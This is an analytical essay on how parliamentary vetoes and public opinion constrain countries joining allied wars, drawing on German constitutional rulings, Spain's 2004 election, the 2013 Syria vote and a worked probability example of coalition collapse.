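The flights over Turkey met both conditions. Iraq had threatened every American ally in the region. From 20 March, NATO's rules allowed its forces to attack aircraft that entered Turkish airspace with clearly hostile intent, and surveillance, previously eight to ten hours a day, had become continuous. If Iraq had attacked, the AWACS crews would have passed information to the Patriot batteries and could have directed the fighters. Nobody would have had time to consult the Bundestag. The government could not claim an emergency either, because the danger had been growing for weeks.

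The judges added that they would review such questions in full and resolve doubts in parliament's favour. They are therefore much stricter about whether the Bundestag must vote than about whether a mission has a lawful purpose. Starmer's argument for not holding a vote in March 2026 would have failed in Germany, at least for German forces, because the court held that it did not matter whether the crews would only have been defending Turkey.

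The case also exposed a problem for Germany's allies. Lieutenant General Johann-Georg Dora, who had commanded the AWACS unit, testified that Germany could not in practice have withdrawn its soldiers, because they were too numerous and command of the unit alternated between Germans and Americans. A German withdrawal would have made the whole unit's future uncertain and forced NATO to end the operation. When a country's soldiers serve in every crew, its refusal can do more than withhold a separate battalion would, because it can ground aircraft that the other governments have agreed to send.

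The judges saw this as a reason to vote early, since a refusal before the mission harms the alliance less than a recall during it. But it also puts pressure on the Bundestag, because members who believe a refusal would cripple an allied unit may feel they have little choice but to approve.

### Allied weapons on German soil

Hosting an ally's forces falls under older, less strict law. In 1983 the government allowed the United States to equip its forces in Germany with nuclear-armed Pershing-2 and cruise missiles. The Greens argued that this required an act of parliament. They wanted the court to hear experts on their claims that a Pershing-2 could reach the area around Moscow in 12 to 14 minutes and that the missiles would let the United States pursue military aims outside NATO's purposes.

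The Federal Constitutional Court (1984) held that the Basic Law does not make every important act of foreign policy depend on legislation, and that the government may provide territory for allied forces within a defensive alliance. The court would overrule the government's assessments of foreign and defence policy only if they were manifestly arbitrary.

The ruling strengthens the case that a chancellor could let American bombers use a German base without asking the Bundestag. It does not settle the matter, because it came ten years before the parliamentary reservation and dealt with weapons meant to protect Germany, not with an attack on a distant country. The case would be weaker if German soldiers guided the bombers from German soil. The Parliamentary Participation Act covers only deployments abroad, but in 2008 the court held that an ordinary statute can't conclusively define what the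 constitution means by a deployment.

### More than 140 votes and no refusal

Wagner counted more than 140 Bundestag votes on deployments between the end of the Cold War and early 2017. It rejected none of the government's requests. In the same period, the US Congress authorised military interventions three times.

The German total is so high partly because mandates usually last about a year and the government needs a new vote to renew them. The Bundestag voted 18 times on the NATO-led force in Afghanistan alone. Small missions need votes too. Wagner gives the example of a UN mission in Liberia to which Germany could send no more than five soldiers. In 2026 members voted on renewing a mandate for up to 50 soldiers in Bosnia (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Fortführung des Bosnien-Einsatzes der Bundeswehr*). A list of 140 approvals therefore includes many decisions that were never in doubt,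 so it is weaker evidence of how the Bundestag would treat a request to join a major war.

On average, about 13 per cent of Bundestag votes on military deployments were against. Even in the most divided term, 1990 to 1994, the average was no more than 23 per cent. Parties further to the right were more supportive, and being in government also raised a party's support.

| Party | Voting on deployments, 1990 to 2016 |
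|---|---|
| The Left and its predecessor, the PDS | Consistently against |
| Greens | Unanimously against in 1990–94; in government, 4.7 per cent against in 1998–2002 and 1.2 per cent in 2002–05 |
| SPD | Strongest support in government, less in opposition |
| FDP | Almost unanimous support in government until 1998, then a marked dip in opposition |
| CDU/CSU | Almost unanimous support in government; at least 89 per cent in favour in opposition |

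The Greens' change is the most striking. Some of their members still doubted the use of force, but voting against a mission now meant voting against their own ministers.

A vote on 12 November 2026 was much closer than these averages. The government asked to extend German participation in Irini, an EU naval mission in the Mediterranean, for a year with up to 300 soldiers. The UN resolution that had allowed the mission to inspect ships for weapons bound for Libya had lapsed in May, and the government wanted Irini to act against the "shadow fleet" of ships that evade sanctions as well. The motion passed by 314 votes to 270, with three abstentions, according to abgeordnetenwatch's *Bundeswehr soll Einsatz im Mittelmeer (EUNAVFOR MED IRINI) verlängern* (2026). Only one Green member voted for it.

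About 46 per cent of the votes cast were against the motion, which would have failed if 22 supporters had changed sides. The governing CDU/CSU and SPD held 328 of the 630 seats that month, according to party figures in the Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026). With full attendance and a united opposition, a dozen or so coalition rebels could defeat a deployment. An ally that relied on the Bundestag's perfect record of approval would underestimate this risk.

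### A veto that works before the vote

Researchers explain the lack of refusals in two ways. One explanation, which Wagner attributes to Klaus Brummer, is that the majority in a parliamentary system rarely turns against the government it supports, so the veto has little practical effect. The other is that ministers find out what members will accept and ask only for that. Ministers generally want a broad majority for sending troops, so they consult their own backbenchers and often the opposition, and may reduce the size of the force or narrow its task.

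The 2015 mandate fits the second explanation. The government had agreed to take part against Islamic State only if Germany stayed out of direct combat, and it won three quarters of the votes. Wagner also cites research by Stephen Saideman and David Auerswald, who link powerful parliaments with "caveats", restrictions on what a country's troops may do in a joint operation. But ministers may have wanted to avoid combat for their own reasons.

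Under either explanation, the Bundestag would refuse almost no missions, so counting refusals can't show which explanation is right. Missions that the government reduced or never proposed because it feared opposition in the Bundestag would be better evidence, and Libya is the best-known possible example.

### Libya in 2011

On 17 March 2011 the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya from Muammar Gaddafi's army. Germany, then a council member, abstained along with Russia, China, India and Brazil, while its main allies voted in favour. When NATO began to enforce the arms embargo, Germany took its ships in the Mediterranean out of NATO command and withdrew its soldiers from the AWACS crews there.

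German law does not explain Germany's abstention on the Security Council resolution on Libya. Ministers can vote in the Council without asking the Bundestag, and voting for the resolution would not have obliged Germany to send forces. The Basic Law's limit on the purposes of deployments was no obstacle either, since a NATO operation with a UN mandate clearly qualifies as collective security. The government, a coalition of the CDU/CSU and the FDP, never submitted a motion to the Bundestag on joining the campaign. It said it did not want German soldiers in a war in Libya.

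The law helps explain why Germany withdrew the aircrews. In 2003 Schröder opposed the war in Iraq but left German crews flying over Turkey without a Bundestag vote. After the court's 2008 judgment, Chancellor Angela Merkel could hardly do the same in a campaign where the aircraft were likely to direct combat, so she had to ask for a mandate or bring the crews home.

If the government had wanted to fly over the Mediterranean, it could have asked the Bundestag for a mandate without much delay. On 25 March, eight days after the abstention, the Bundestag approved German crews for AWACS flights over Afghanistan, which the government had offered partly to relieve its allies.

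Ministers may still have avoided a commitment because they expected a difficult vote in the Bundestag. Important state elections were also days away, and most Germans opposed taking part. But the government's stated objection was to the war itself, and there is no clear sign that it wanted to join but expected the Bundestag to refuse. Libya is therefore weak evidence that the veto deters missions, but good evidence that it can leave an allied unit short of personnel when a government is reluctant to take part.

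NATO kept its AWACS aircraft flying in the 2011 Libyan campaign without the Germans. Dora's warning that the unit could not work without German personnel was too pessimistic in that case, though it helped that German crews were taking over flights elsewhere.

### The Rühe Commission

Allies' complaints about Libya added to an older worry that Germany could not build joint units with neighbours who doubted it would let those units be used. In 2014 the CDU/CSU and the SPD, again governing together, set up a commission under former defence minister Volker Rühe to reconcile military integration with the Bundestag's rights.

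Its report of June 2015 proposed modest changes. One would have exempted officers in NATO and EU headquarters from the Act, giving much of the existing practice a firmer legal basis. Another would have required the government to report each year on the joint military capabilities for which allies depend on Germany, so that the Bundestag could debate those commitments before a crisis.

The two governing parties introduced a bill based on the report, but by February 2017 the CDU/CSU had halted it. According to Wagner, they had concluded that it would narrow the government's freedom of action rather than widen it. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended that year.

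Exempting joint units entirely from the need for Bundestag approval, as Christian Democrats have long wanted, would probably require more than an ordinary law. In its 2009 judgment on the EU's Lisbon Treaty, the Constitutional Court held that the requirement of parliamentary approval "is not open to integration". On that reading, the Bundestag can't hand the EU the decision to deploy German soldiers, even those serving in joint units.

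## Public opinion as a constraint without a vote

German courts can enforce the Bundestag's right to vote on a deployment, but no court enforces public opinion. Voters can still keep a country out of an allied war, or bring its troops home from one, in three ways.

Ministers may turn an ally down because they expect voters to punish them, though such decisions seldom leave much evidence. Legislators may defect from their own government because they share their constituents' objections or fear for their seats. Their defection can block participation only where parliament votes on it, as it did in Turkey in March 2003. Voters may also elect a party that opposed the war, but by then the troops have usually been deployed, and because voters choose between parties on many issues, it is hard to say which one decided the result. Both problems apply to the best-known example, Spain's election of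 March 2004.

### Spain joins the Iraq coalition

José María Aznar's conservative government supported the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 against the will of every other political force and of the overwhelming majority of citizens, according to Lago and Montero (2006) in *The 2004 Election in Spain*. Aznar could ignore them. His People's Party (PP) held 183 of the 350 seats in the lower house, and Spain's constitution gives the head of government control of foreign and defence policy, as *War, Terrorism and Elections*, a study for the Elcano Royal Institute in Madrid, points out. Spain did not pass the law requiring parliament to approve missions abroad until 2005.

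Voters had their first chance to respond in the local elections of 25 May 2003, about two months after the invasion began. The PP won 34.3 per cent of the vote, down from 34.4 per cent in the previous local elections, and finished half a point behind the Socialists (PSOE). Local elections are an imperfect test of opinion on a war, but these results gave Aznar little reason to think Iraq would bring down his government.

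By early 2004 his party looked likely to win the general election under a new candidate, Mariano Rajoy. Lago and Montero list ten polls taken between January and 6 March. All ten put the PP ahead, by 2.2 to 6.7 points, with an average lead of five.

### The bombings and the election

On the morning of 11 March 2004, three days before Spain's general election, Islamist terrorists set off ten bombs on commuter trains in Madrid and killed 191 people. The government almost immediately blamed ETA, the Basque separatist group.

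The government had an electoral reason to prefer that explanation. Spaniards had lived with ETA for decades and did not hold governments responsible for its attacks. Most also approved of the PP's record against it. If al-Qaeda had planted the bombs, voters would connect them with Iraq. Rajoy told a newspaper on 13 March that he was "morally convinced" of ETA's guilt, and crowds protested outside PP offices that day over the government's handling of the information. A parliamentary commission later concluded that ministers had manipulated the information.

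The PSOE won by 42.6 per cent to 37.7, and turnout rose by seven points to 75.7 per cent. The next day its leader, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, promised to bring Spain's troops home from Iraq unless the United Nations took control there (Mignot 2004, *A closer look*). His government withdrew them in 2004.

### What decided the Spanish result

Lago and Montero doubt that the bombings overturned a certain PP victory. They describe the race beforehand as a technical tie, because the gap was narrowing and surveys from 10 to 12 March ranged from a one-point PP lead to a 2.6-point PSOE lead. But the bombings happened on the second of those three days. The ten earlier polls are better evidence, and all of them showed the PP ahead, which doesn't look like a tie even if some of the leads were within the margin of error. Unless the polls all underestimated the PSOE, the PP would probably have won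 without the bombings.

After the election, the polling firm Demoscopia asked nearly 3,000 people about their vote. About 5 per cent said that they had voted only because of the attacks, and another 5 per cent that they had switched parties. Nineteen per cent connected their vote with the government's policy on Iraq, and 16 per cent with the information it gave about the bombings. In both groups, about 60 per cent of those who disclosed their choice had voted Socialist.

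These answers probably exaggerate the swing. In the survey, 1,139 people said they had voted for the PSOE and 589 for the PP, although the PSOE actually won by five points. Some PP voters must have refused to answer or claimed to have backed the winner, and people who misreport their vote may also misreport their reasons.

*War, Terrorism and Elections* combines post-election polls, postal-vote applications and other data to estimate that the attacks brought out 1.7 million people who had not planned to vote, kept 300,000 at home and changed how 1.1 million voted. The PSOE won by fewer than 1.3 million votes, so effects of that size could easily have decided the election.

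The study concludes that the Socialists would not have won without the attacks, the intervention in Iraq and an existing desire for change, and that the dispute over information reinforced all three. The desire for change was half-hearted. In a poll published that February, 53 per cent of respondents did not think the PP deserved another four years, but 55 per cent disagreed that it was time for the Socialists to return.

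The Iraq war probably turned the bombings against the government. Terrorist attacks often help the leader in office, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 helped President Bush, but many Spanish voters believed that their leader had put them in danger by joining an unpopular war. The effect of the government's handling of the news is harder to measure. The Tow Center's *The Madrid Attacks and the Election of 2004* lists the government's erroneous messaging among the causes of its defeat. But voters learned within the same three days that al-Qaeda was responsible and that ministers had blamed others, so no survey can cleanly separate anger about Iraq from anger about being misled.

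### Governments that went ahead anyway

Other leaders besides Aznar also defied the public over Iraq. *Balancing Domestic Oversight with Collective Responsibility* (Morgan, 2021) cites research by Dieterich and colleagues on 25 European democracies, which found that the British and Danish parliaments endorsed sending troops despite overwhelming public opposition. The Danish case is more telling because Denmark's parliament had a legal veto and chose not to use it.

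According to *Endgame for the West in Afghanistan?*, American support for the war in Afghanistan fell from as high as 91 per cent in early 2002 to between 50 and 60 per cent by 2008. Support also dropped in Britain, Canada, Australia, France and Germany. Yet almost every NATO member kept troops in Afghanistan until 2013 or 2014.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argued in 2010 that agreement among political elites held the coalition together. The main parties in each country wanted to support NATO, and most had shared responsibility for the mission at some point, so none could easily campaign against it. Saideman (2015), who summarises her argument in *Surveys and Realities of NATO's Past*, found no correlation between public support and a country's willingness to fight, which he judged by whether its troops could serve in the dangerous south and east and take part in offensive operations.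 Most governments loosened their restrictions as the war became less popular. Germany, for example, began to allow offensive operations in 2009.

The scholar Roland Paris disagreed. He measured each country's contribution by combining its deaths per head of population with the share of its armed forces that it sent, and found that countries with more public support generally contributed more, except Britain and Poland. Saideman replied that this result depended on Paris's 40 per cent threshold for high support. If the threshold were five points lower, nearly every country would count as supportive, and if it were five points higher, Canada would no longer fit the pattern. With so few countries, neither comparison is conclusive. The change over time is stronger evidence for Saideman, because a government that feared its voters would probably not have given its troops more dangerous work while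 support was falling.

The Dutch government collapsed in February 2010 after its parties stopped agreeing on the country's military mission. The Christian Democrats wanted to discuss a NATO request to extend the mission for a second time, and their coalition partner, the Labour Party, refused. Dutch troops left combat before most of their allies.

*War and the Inner Circle* (Saunders, 2015) describes elite consensus as an important determinant of public support for a government's policy, even in wartime. In Afghanistan, agreement between the major parties did not prevent support from falling, but it left unhappy voters with no major party to turn to.

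### Reading public opinion into the Iran war

Public opinion can explain only part of what Britain did at the start of the 2026 war on Iran. Keir Starmer refused the first American request for bases and granted the second within a weekend, and the public is unlikely to have changed its mind in between. He said that by the time of the second request, Iran's retaliation had put up to 300,000 British citizens in the region at risk.

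Starmer explained his first refusal by citing the lessons of Iraq, which he took to be that offensive action needed a legal basis and a coherent plan for the aftermath. Conservatives shouted "shame" and his own backbenchers supported him loudly, according to The Irish Times' *Starmer's cautious Iran policy sparks Tory fury and Trump disappointment*. His stated view, his party's mood and any fear of the voters were all reasons to refuse, so it is impossible to tell from the refusal which of them mattered. The Spanish and German refusals that month present the same problem. Even a poll showing a large majority against the war would not solve it, because a government would have refused whether it agreed with the majority or feared it.

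Concern about public opinion may be easier to see in how Britain helped. British aircraft would not join the American strikes, the arrangement did not include the British base on Cyprus, and Andy Burnham later renewed the permission without announcing it. Each choice could have had military or diplomatic reasons, but all three would make the war less visible to British voters.

### Experiments on legislators and voters

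Experiments can separate the influence of public opinion from a politician's own views, because researchers can vary what participants learn about the public while keeping everything else the same. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019) did this with current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*.

The participating members read about ten armed terrorists who had entered northern Israel through a tunnel and wounded several soldiers before some of them escaped to Lebanon. The government was considering an attack on their bases, and the security establishment disagreed about it. In half the versions of the scenario, more than 75 per cent of voters wanted an attack, and the public held demonstrations and wrote letters supporting one. The other half described equally strong public opposition. Members were more willing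 to use force if they read that the public supported it. They also expected a government that defied public opinion to suffer serious political damage.

The experiment was small, with 87 participants out of 288 people contacted, and about three quarters of those who took part had already left the Knesset, according to the article's *Supplementary Information*. If the two groups were about equal in size, only a difference of at least roughly 20 percentage points would be clearly distinguishable from chance, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Left-wing members were over-represented and religious parties under-represented. The scenario also concerned an attack on Israel itself, and legislators may respond differently when an ally asks for help with a distant war.

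Members answered anonymously, so voters could not punish them for their answers, yet public opinion still influenced them. They may have formed a habit of taking it into account, or believed that a democracy should not fight without public consent.

The same researchers also tested whether voters choose politicians for their security policies. They asked citizens in Israel and the United States to choose between invented parties or candidates whose characteristics varied at random. Security policy mattered about as much as economic and religious policy, and far more than a candidate's gender, race or experience. This supports the idea that elections can change a country's military policy, although real campaigns rarely give every issue equal prominence, as the survey's tables did.

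Other experiments have tested whether a treaty makes the public more willing to fight. Tomz and Weeks (2021), in *Military Alliances and Public Support for War*, found that an alliance greatly increased Americans' willingness to defend a country under attack. Respondents worried about their country's reputation and felt a moral obligation to keep its word. The alliance made the biggest difference when intervention was costly, little was at stake for the United States and the victim was not a democracy, which is when an ally might most expect to be let down.

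*How membership in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization transforms public support for war* (Tomz, Weeks and Bansak, 2023) reports an experiment with more than 14,000 voters in 13 NATO countries, conducted in May and June 2022. Each voter read a scenario in which Russia had attacked Bosnia, Finland, Georgia or Sweden, with the victim randomly described as a NATO member or a non-member. On average, 45 per cent wanted their country to defend a non-member and 74 per cent a member. Membership raised support by between 23 and 35 percentage points in every country surveyed. The increase was larger among people who valued their own country's membership, so politicians who disparage NATO may weaken this effect.

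The effect also exists outside NATO, but it is weaker. Peace Research Center Prague's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally?* describes a six-country experiment in which the effect was largest in Britain, followed by the United States, Russia and China, and smallest in India and Brazil.

The 74 per cent figure may overstate the support a government could count on in a quieter period or after the first casualties. Respondents didn't have to fight, and Russia had invaded Ukraine only months before the NATO experiment. In a Pew survey discussed by Saideman in 2015, fewer than 40 per cent of Germans supported defending an ally against Russia. The difference between members and non-members is more trustworthy, because both groups of respondents answered at the same time.

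### When opinion binds a government

Four conditions are often thought to make public opposition effective: the issue is prominent, elites are divided, an election is near, and the country is free to stay out of the war. The cases support some of these conditions better than others.

| Case | Position of the parties | General election | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, 2003 | Governing party split; opposition against | Four months earlier | Refused American troops |
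| Spain, 2003 | Government in favour; all others against | A year away | Joined |
| Britain, 2003 | Governing party split; main opposition in favour | Two years away | Joined |
| Spain, 2004 | New government against | Just held | Withdrew |
| Netherlands, 2010 | Governing coalition split | Followed the government's collapse | Left combat early |
| Britain, 2013 | Governing parties split; main opposition against | Nearly two years away | Stayed out |

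Division among politicians is the best-supported explanation for when public opposition constrains a government, provided that it includes people whose votes the government needs. Every other party in Spain's parliament opposed José María Aznar over Iraq, but he joined the war anyway because his own majority held. Tony Blair could replace the votes of Labour rebels with Conservative ones. In Turkey in 2003, the Netherlands in 2010 and Britain in 2013, the governments could not replace the support they had lost.

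Public opposition seems to constrain a government only when the war is a prominent issue, and even then not always. Spaniards overwhelmingly opposed the Iraq war in 2003 but still gave the governing People's Party (PP) almost the same share of the vote as before in that year's local elections. The war became a far greater electoral threat to the government once voters connected it with the deaths in the 2004 Madrid bombings. In most countries with troops in Afghanistan, the main parties did not want to make the war a prominent issue.

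Legislators can defect at any time, not just when an election is near. Turkey's parliament refused the American troops only four months after a general election, and Cameron lost his vote with nearly two years of his term left. But an approaching election may make ministers more cautious about proposing a mission, which is one possible explanation for Germany's abstention over Libya in 2011.

No treaty required the deployments in the table that countries refused or ended. The NATO experiment suggests that a treaty obligation would have made the public considerably more willing to take part. Opposition to a war of choice is therefore poor evidence that the same voters would abandon an ally under attack.

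## How one partner's refusal affects the rest of a coalition

When a domestic veto keeps one country out of a war, its partners must decide whether to go on without it. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without Turkey's help. Ten years later it was preparing to strike Syria alongside Britain and France, but after the House of Commons voted no, none of the three attacked.

### What a refusal takes away

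A refusal may deprive a coalition of forces or territory, but other partners can often replace them. After Spain refused the use of its bases in March 2026, 15 American aircraft left Rota and Morón, and at least seven of them landed at Ramstein in Germany, according to flight-tracking data in Reuters' *Spain refuses to let US use bases for Iran attacks* (2026). The United States found another host in July, when Bulgaria's parliament took five days to approve an American request to station up to eight refuelling aircraft and 250 personnel in the country until 1 October. The vote was 136 to 13, with two abstentions, according to The Times of Israel's *Bulgarian parliament votes to allow US to station refueling planes* (2026).

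Territory is harder to replace when only one country is in the right place. Refuelling aircraft can fly from many bases, but an army invading northern Iraq by land in 2003 had to come through Turkey, because the region's only other foreign neighbours were Iran and Syria.

A refusal can also cost a coalition legitimacy. According to Gani (2013), Britain is normally the first country to lend legitimacy to American interventions, and its refusal over Syria was an unexpected setback for President Obama. A leader who loses an ally's support can seek legitimacy elsewhere, for example from the UN Security Council or the national legislature, though this may be harder to obtain. A commentator in the New Statesman noted that Obama did not consult Congress over Libya in 2011, when he had UN backing, but did so over Syria, when he faced acting alone.

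Partners also share the cost of a war. The United States can easily pay for a few days of missile strikes, but a long war is harder to fund, so partners who might leave can influence the terms for everyone. In the Miller Center's *Ben Rhodes Oral History, interview 2*, Obama's deputy national security adviser recalled a NATO summit in Lisbon where David Cameron and other leaders whose voters had little enthusiasm for the war in Afghanistan insisted that the mission end in 2014. Rhodes said the White House had to make that a real deadline to keep the coalition together.

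If a close ally examines the evidence for military action and declines to join, legislators elsewhere have a reason to doubt the case too. This loss of confidence is the hardest to repair, because no new base or payment will remove the doubt. While Congress was considering military action in Syria, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2013) warned that hesitation by other allies could make the United States look isolated and contribute to a "no" vote.

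### Washington after the British vote

The United States lost little military strength when Britain refused to take part in 2013. Five American destroyers were already in the Mediterranean, ready to fire cruise missiles, according to *The Obama Doctrine* (Goldberg, 2016), an article based on long interviews with the president and his advisers.

When Obama's National Security Council met soon after the chemical attack of 21 August, the mood favoured bombing. UN inspectors were in Syria, and Obama told Samantha Power, his ambassador to the UN, to get them out, but the inspectors stayed all week. Meanwhile, members of both parties in Congress demanded that Obama ask for authorisation. Rhodes recalled that many of them resented how he had handled the War Powers Resolution over Libya.

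Obama was also having doubts. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, interrupted a morning briefing to tell him that the evidence of Syria's use of sarin was robust but not a "slam dunk". Clapper chose the phrase deliberately, because a former CIA director had used it to assure President Bush about Iraq. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, told Obama that her country would not take part.

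The Commons voted on Thursday 29 August. Officials said that day that Obama was still prepared to go ahead, although he was struggling to assemble a coalition (Landler, Shanker and Sanger, 2013). On Friday afternoon he walked around the White House lawn for an hour with his chief of staff, Denis McDonough, the aide most opposed to military intervention. He then told his startled advisers that there would be no attack the next day and that he wanted Congress to vote. He announced this on Saturday (The White House, *President Obama Speaks on Syria*, 2013).

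In *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With Congressional Leaders*, Obama told a reporter he was open to changing the authorisation's wording if it still let him reduce Syria's ability to use chemical weapons. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a resolution on 4 September, but neither chamber voted on it. Rhodes said it gradually became clear that it lacked the votes to pass, certainly in the House, and that support in the Senate was slipping too.

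### France waits for Congress

President François Hollande did not need his parliament's approval to strike. *Lonely at the front* (Laurenson, 2013) explains that he had promised immediately after the attack that France would "punish" the Syrian government, and that he expected to act with Britain and the United States. Manuel Valls, then a minister and later prime minister, told Goldberg that France had already seen the targets and was "absolutely certain" that Washington would go ahead.

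On 3 September Hollande said he would wait for the vote in Congress and France would not strike alone (Dawn's *French leader to await US Congress vote on Syria* (2013)). He was among the European leaders least constrained at home, but his plans now depended on a foreign legislature. French lawmakers also used Obama's decision to argue for a vote of their own.

Obama's delay on Syria could have brought Britain back into the coalition, but Cameron did not ask MPs to vote again. Malcolm Rifkind, who chaired Parliament's intelligence committee, thought the delay gave them time to consider new evidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Obama’s pause on Syria may prompt British Parliament to reconsider* (2013).

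### The agreement to remove the weapons

At a G20 summit in St Petersburg the week after his change of plan, Obama told President Putin that the United States would not need to strike if Russia made Syria give up its chemical weapons. Days later John Kerry, the secretary of state, said offhandedly that President Assad could avoid an attack by handing them all over. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, took up the idea, as PBS Frontline recounts. Rhodes said he still did not know which government had raised it first. The United States and Russia agreed on a plan in mid-September, and the Security Council backed it that month in Resolution 2118.

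The agreement probably removed more weapons than the strikes would have destroyed. The Century Foundation cites a Pentagon estimate that air attacks could destroy only 25 to 30 per cent of the arsenal. The journalist Joby Warrick, whose book is the subject of the Wilson Center's *RED LINE*, argues that the agreement deprived Assad of most of his nerve agents and production equipment, even though Syria cheated. But the agreement did not stop chemical attacks. According to Lawfare, 77 per cent of those recorded through 2015 came after the resolution.

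It is also unclear whether the coalition's troubles weakened its threat. Senator Tim Kaine argued that the threat of force must have been credible, because Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons. Rhodes thought the agreement reduced the chemical danger more than a strike would have, but accepted that Obama's restraint might have encouraged Russia and Iran to intervene more heavily on Assad's side.

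### How much the British vote caused

Strong writes that Obama, "having lost his main ally", postponed action indefinitely. The postponement did follow that loss, but the participants describe several other causes for it.

Obama gave Goldberg four reasons for not striking Syria. UN inspectors were still there, and Cameron's failure to win over his parliament was "a second major factor". The third reason, which Obama called the most important, was that missiles could not destroy the chemical weapons themselves, so Assad might survive and boast of having defied an unlawful American attack. The fourth was Obama's long-held belief that a president's power to use force was broad but not unlimited.

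In January 2017, John Kerry said that Parliament "shot [Cameron] down" and that Cameron's decision to consult MPs had pushed Obama to consult Congress about striking Syria (Fox News, *Secretary of State Kerry offers parting thoughts*). He also mentioned American lawmakers' reluctance (Military Times, 2017). But Kerry was not in the Oval Office when Obama explained his decision, and learned of it only later that evening.

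Rhodes, who was in the room, gives the vote the least weight. On the Friday, after the British result was known, he was still working on a plan to announce the strikes. In recounting events, he put the demands from Congress before the British vote, although he said he could not remember the exact order. He was "very confident" that Obama would have bombed Syria straight away if the inspectors had not been there. If he is right, the strikes would have happened before the Commons could vote, and the inspectors' presence mattered more than Cameron's defeat.

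All three men spoke years afterwards. By then Obama was proud of his decision and had reason to present it as carefully considered, while Kerry, who had argued for strikes, had reason to point to London. Reports from the time do support the idea that Britain influenced Obama's decision. Hot Air's *Obama changed his mind at the 11th hour* (2013) quotes an account in which officials said the Commons debate had affected him. It also cites a poll in which nearly 80 per cent of Americans wanted him to seek approval from Congress. According to Outside the Beltway's *Obama's Hamlet Act*, Obama also worried that if he ignored Congress this time, it might not support him in a later crisis, perhaps with Iran.

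The British vote probably made Obama more likely to turn to Congress, but it was not the main reason the strikes never happened. A vote in favour would have given him a partner and made it easier to proceed, but it would not have made the missiles more effective or satisfied the members of Congress who wanted a say. Once he had asked Congress, its reluctance was a greater obstacle than Britain's absence.

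### Why Turkey's refusal did not stop the invasion of Iraq

Turkey's refusal in 2003 disrupted its allies' military plans far more than Britain's did in 2013. The United States lost its northern front and had to send an armoured division's equipment to Kuwait, but it invaded Iraq anyway. The American-led coalition also stayed in Iraq after Spain withdrew in 2004.

In 2003 President Bush was determined to invade Iraq and already had authorisation from Congress. The government of Britain, his most important partner, won its parliamentary vote less than three weeks after Turkey's failed. In 2013 Obama had no authorisation and was looking for a way to explain a change of mind. His planned limited strike was also easier to call off than an invasion for which troops had been gathering for months. Two cases this different can't establish a rule, but they show that the amount of military support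 lost when a partner refuses is a poor guide to whether a coalition will hold. The leading country's resolve seems to have mattered more.

### Independent decisions and shared doubts

A coalition can look dependable and still collapse. Suppose, purely for illustration, that five partners each have a 0.8 chance of consenting.

If each of five partners has a 0.8 probability of joining and they decide independently, the chance that all five join is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The chance that exactly four join is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 0.41, because any one of the five could be the partner that refuses. The chance that at least four join is therefore about 0.74. The chance that only one or none joins is 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ + 0.2⁵, or about 0.007.

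Now suppose that a shared doubt, such as one over disputed intelligence, can lower the chance of consent in several countries at once. This doubt arises one time in five and cuts each partner's chance of consenting to 0.3. The rest of the time, each partner's chance is 0.925. The average is still 0.8 (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.925), so each partner looks as reliable as before.

The chance that all five join is now 0.8 × 0.925⁵ + 0.2 × 0.3⁵, or about 0.54. When the doubt arises, the chance that at most one joins is 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴ + 0.7⁵, or about 0.53. Since the doubt arises one time in five, these cases add about 0.11 to the overall chance that at most one joins. The cases without the doubt add almost nothing.

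| Partners that join | Independent decisions | With a shared doubt |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| At least four | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Two or three | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| One or none | 0.007 | 0.11 |

Common causes make full support more likely and collapse much more likely (about 16 times as likely in this example). A planner who knows only how often each partner consents could not tell which column applies.

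Recruiting more partners does little to help when the new partners are exposed to the same doubt as the old ones. If partners decide independently, increasing their number from five to ten cuts the chance that fewer than half join from about 0.06 to 0.006. With the shared doubt, that chance stays at about 0.17.

In this example, an ally can also learn a lot from a single refusal. A refusal raises the probability that the shared doubt is present from 0.2 to 0.7, because 0.14 of each partner's 0.2 chance of refusing comes from cases where it is. The chance that any other given partner will consent then falls from 0.8 to about 0.49, even if the first refusal doesn't influence any of them. If the partners' decisions were independent, that chance would stay at 0.8.

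Memories of Iraq were one such shared source of doubt in 2013. They had made British MPs wary and, according to another Carnegie Endowment commentary, left European and American voters deeply distrustful of foreign intervention. Some of the opposition in Congress would therefore have existed however the Commons had voted.

France's decision had a different cause. Hollande found the evidence convincing and wanted to strike, but he would not do so alone. The calculation leaves out this direct effect of one partner's refusal on another's decision. Including it would make collapse even more likely.

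## Whether parliamentary vetoes make allies less reliable

A parliament that can refuse to send troops can stop its government from helping an ally. But governments that face such a veto may make fewer promises and take more care over the ones they make, so their countries are not necessarily less reliable. Theorists disagree about which effect is stronger. Some researchers have counted how often states honoured alliance treaties in war, and others have compared which democracies joined particular military operations.

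### Bargaining with tied hands

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by being unable to give way. If American negotiators may accept any terms, foreign governments can hold out for more, knowing that the United States would rather concede than lose the agreement. But if a law limits what the negotiators can accept, and Congress will not meet in time to change it, the other side has to settle within that limit or go without an agreement. The limit helps only if the other side knows about it and believes it is real.

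In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a government bargains with foreigners and must also win approval at home for the result. A country's win-set is the set of agreements that would pass at home, and two governments can make a lasting deal only where their win-sets overlap. During the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, American negotiators used their small win-set as leverage by warning Panama that any treaty had to satisfy 67 senators.

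A small win-set can also prevent a deal. Suppose an ally will accept no fewer than 3,000 troops, and the government it asks would send up to 9,000. If they split the difference, they settle on 6,000. If both know that parliament will approve no more than 5,000, the midpoint falls to 4,000, and the government sends 2,000 fewer soldiers. But suppose they know only that parliament's limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 2,000 and 6,000. Parliament will then reject a deal for 4,000 half the time. Even a deal for the ally's minimum of 3,000 will fail one time in four.

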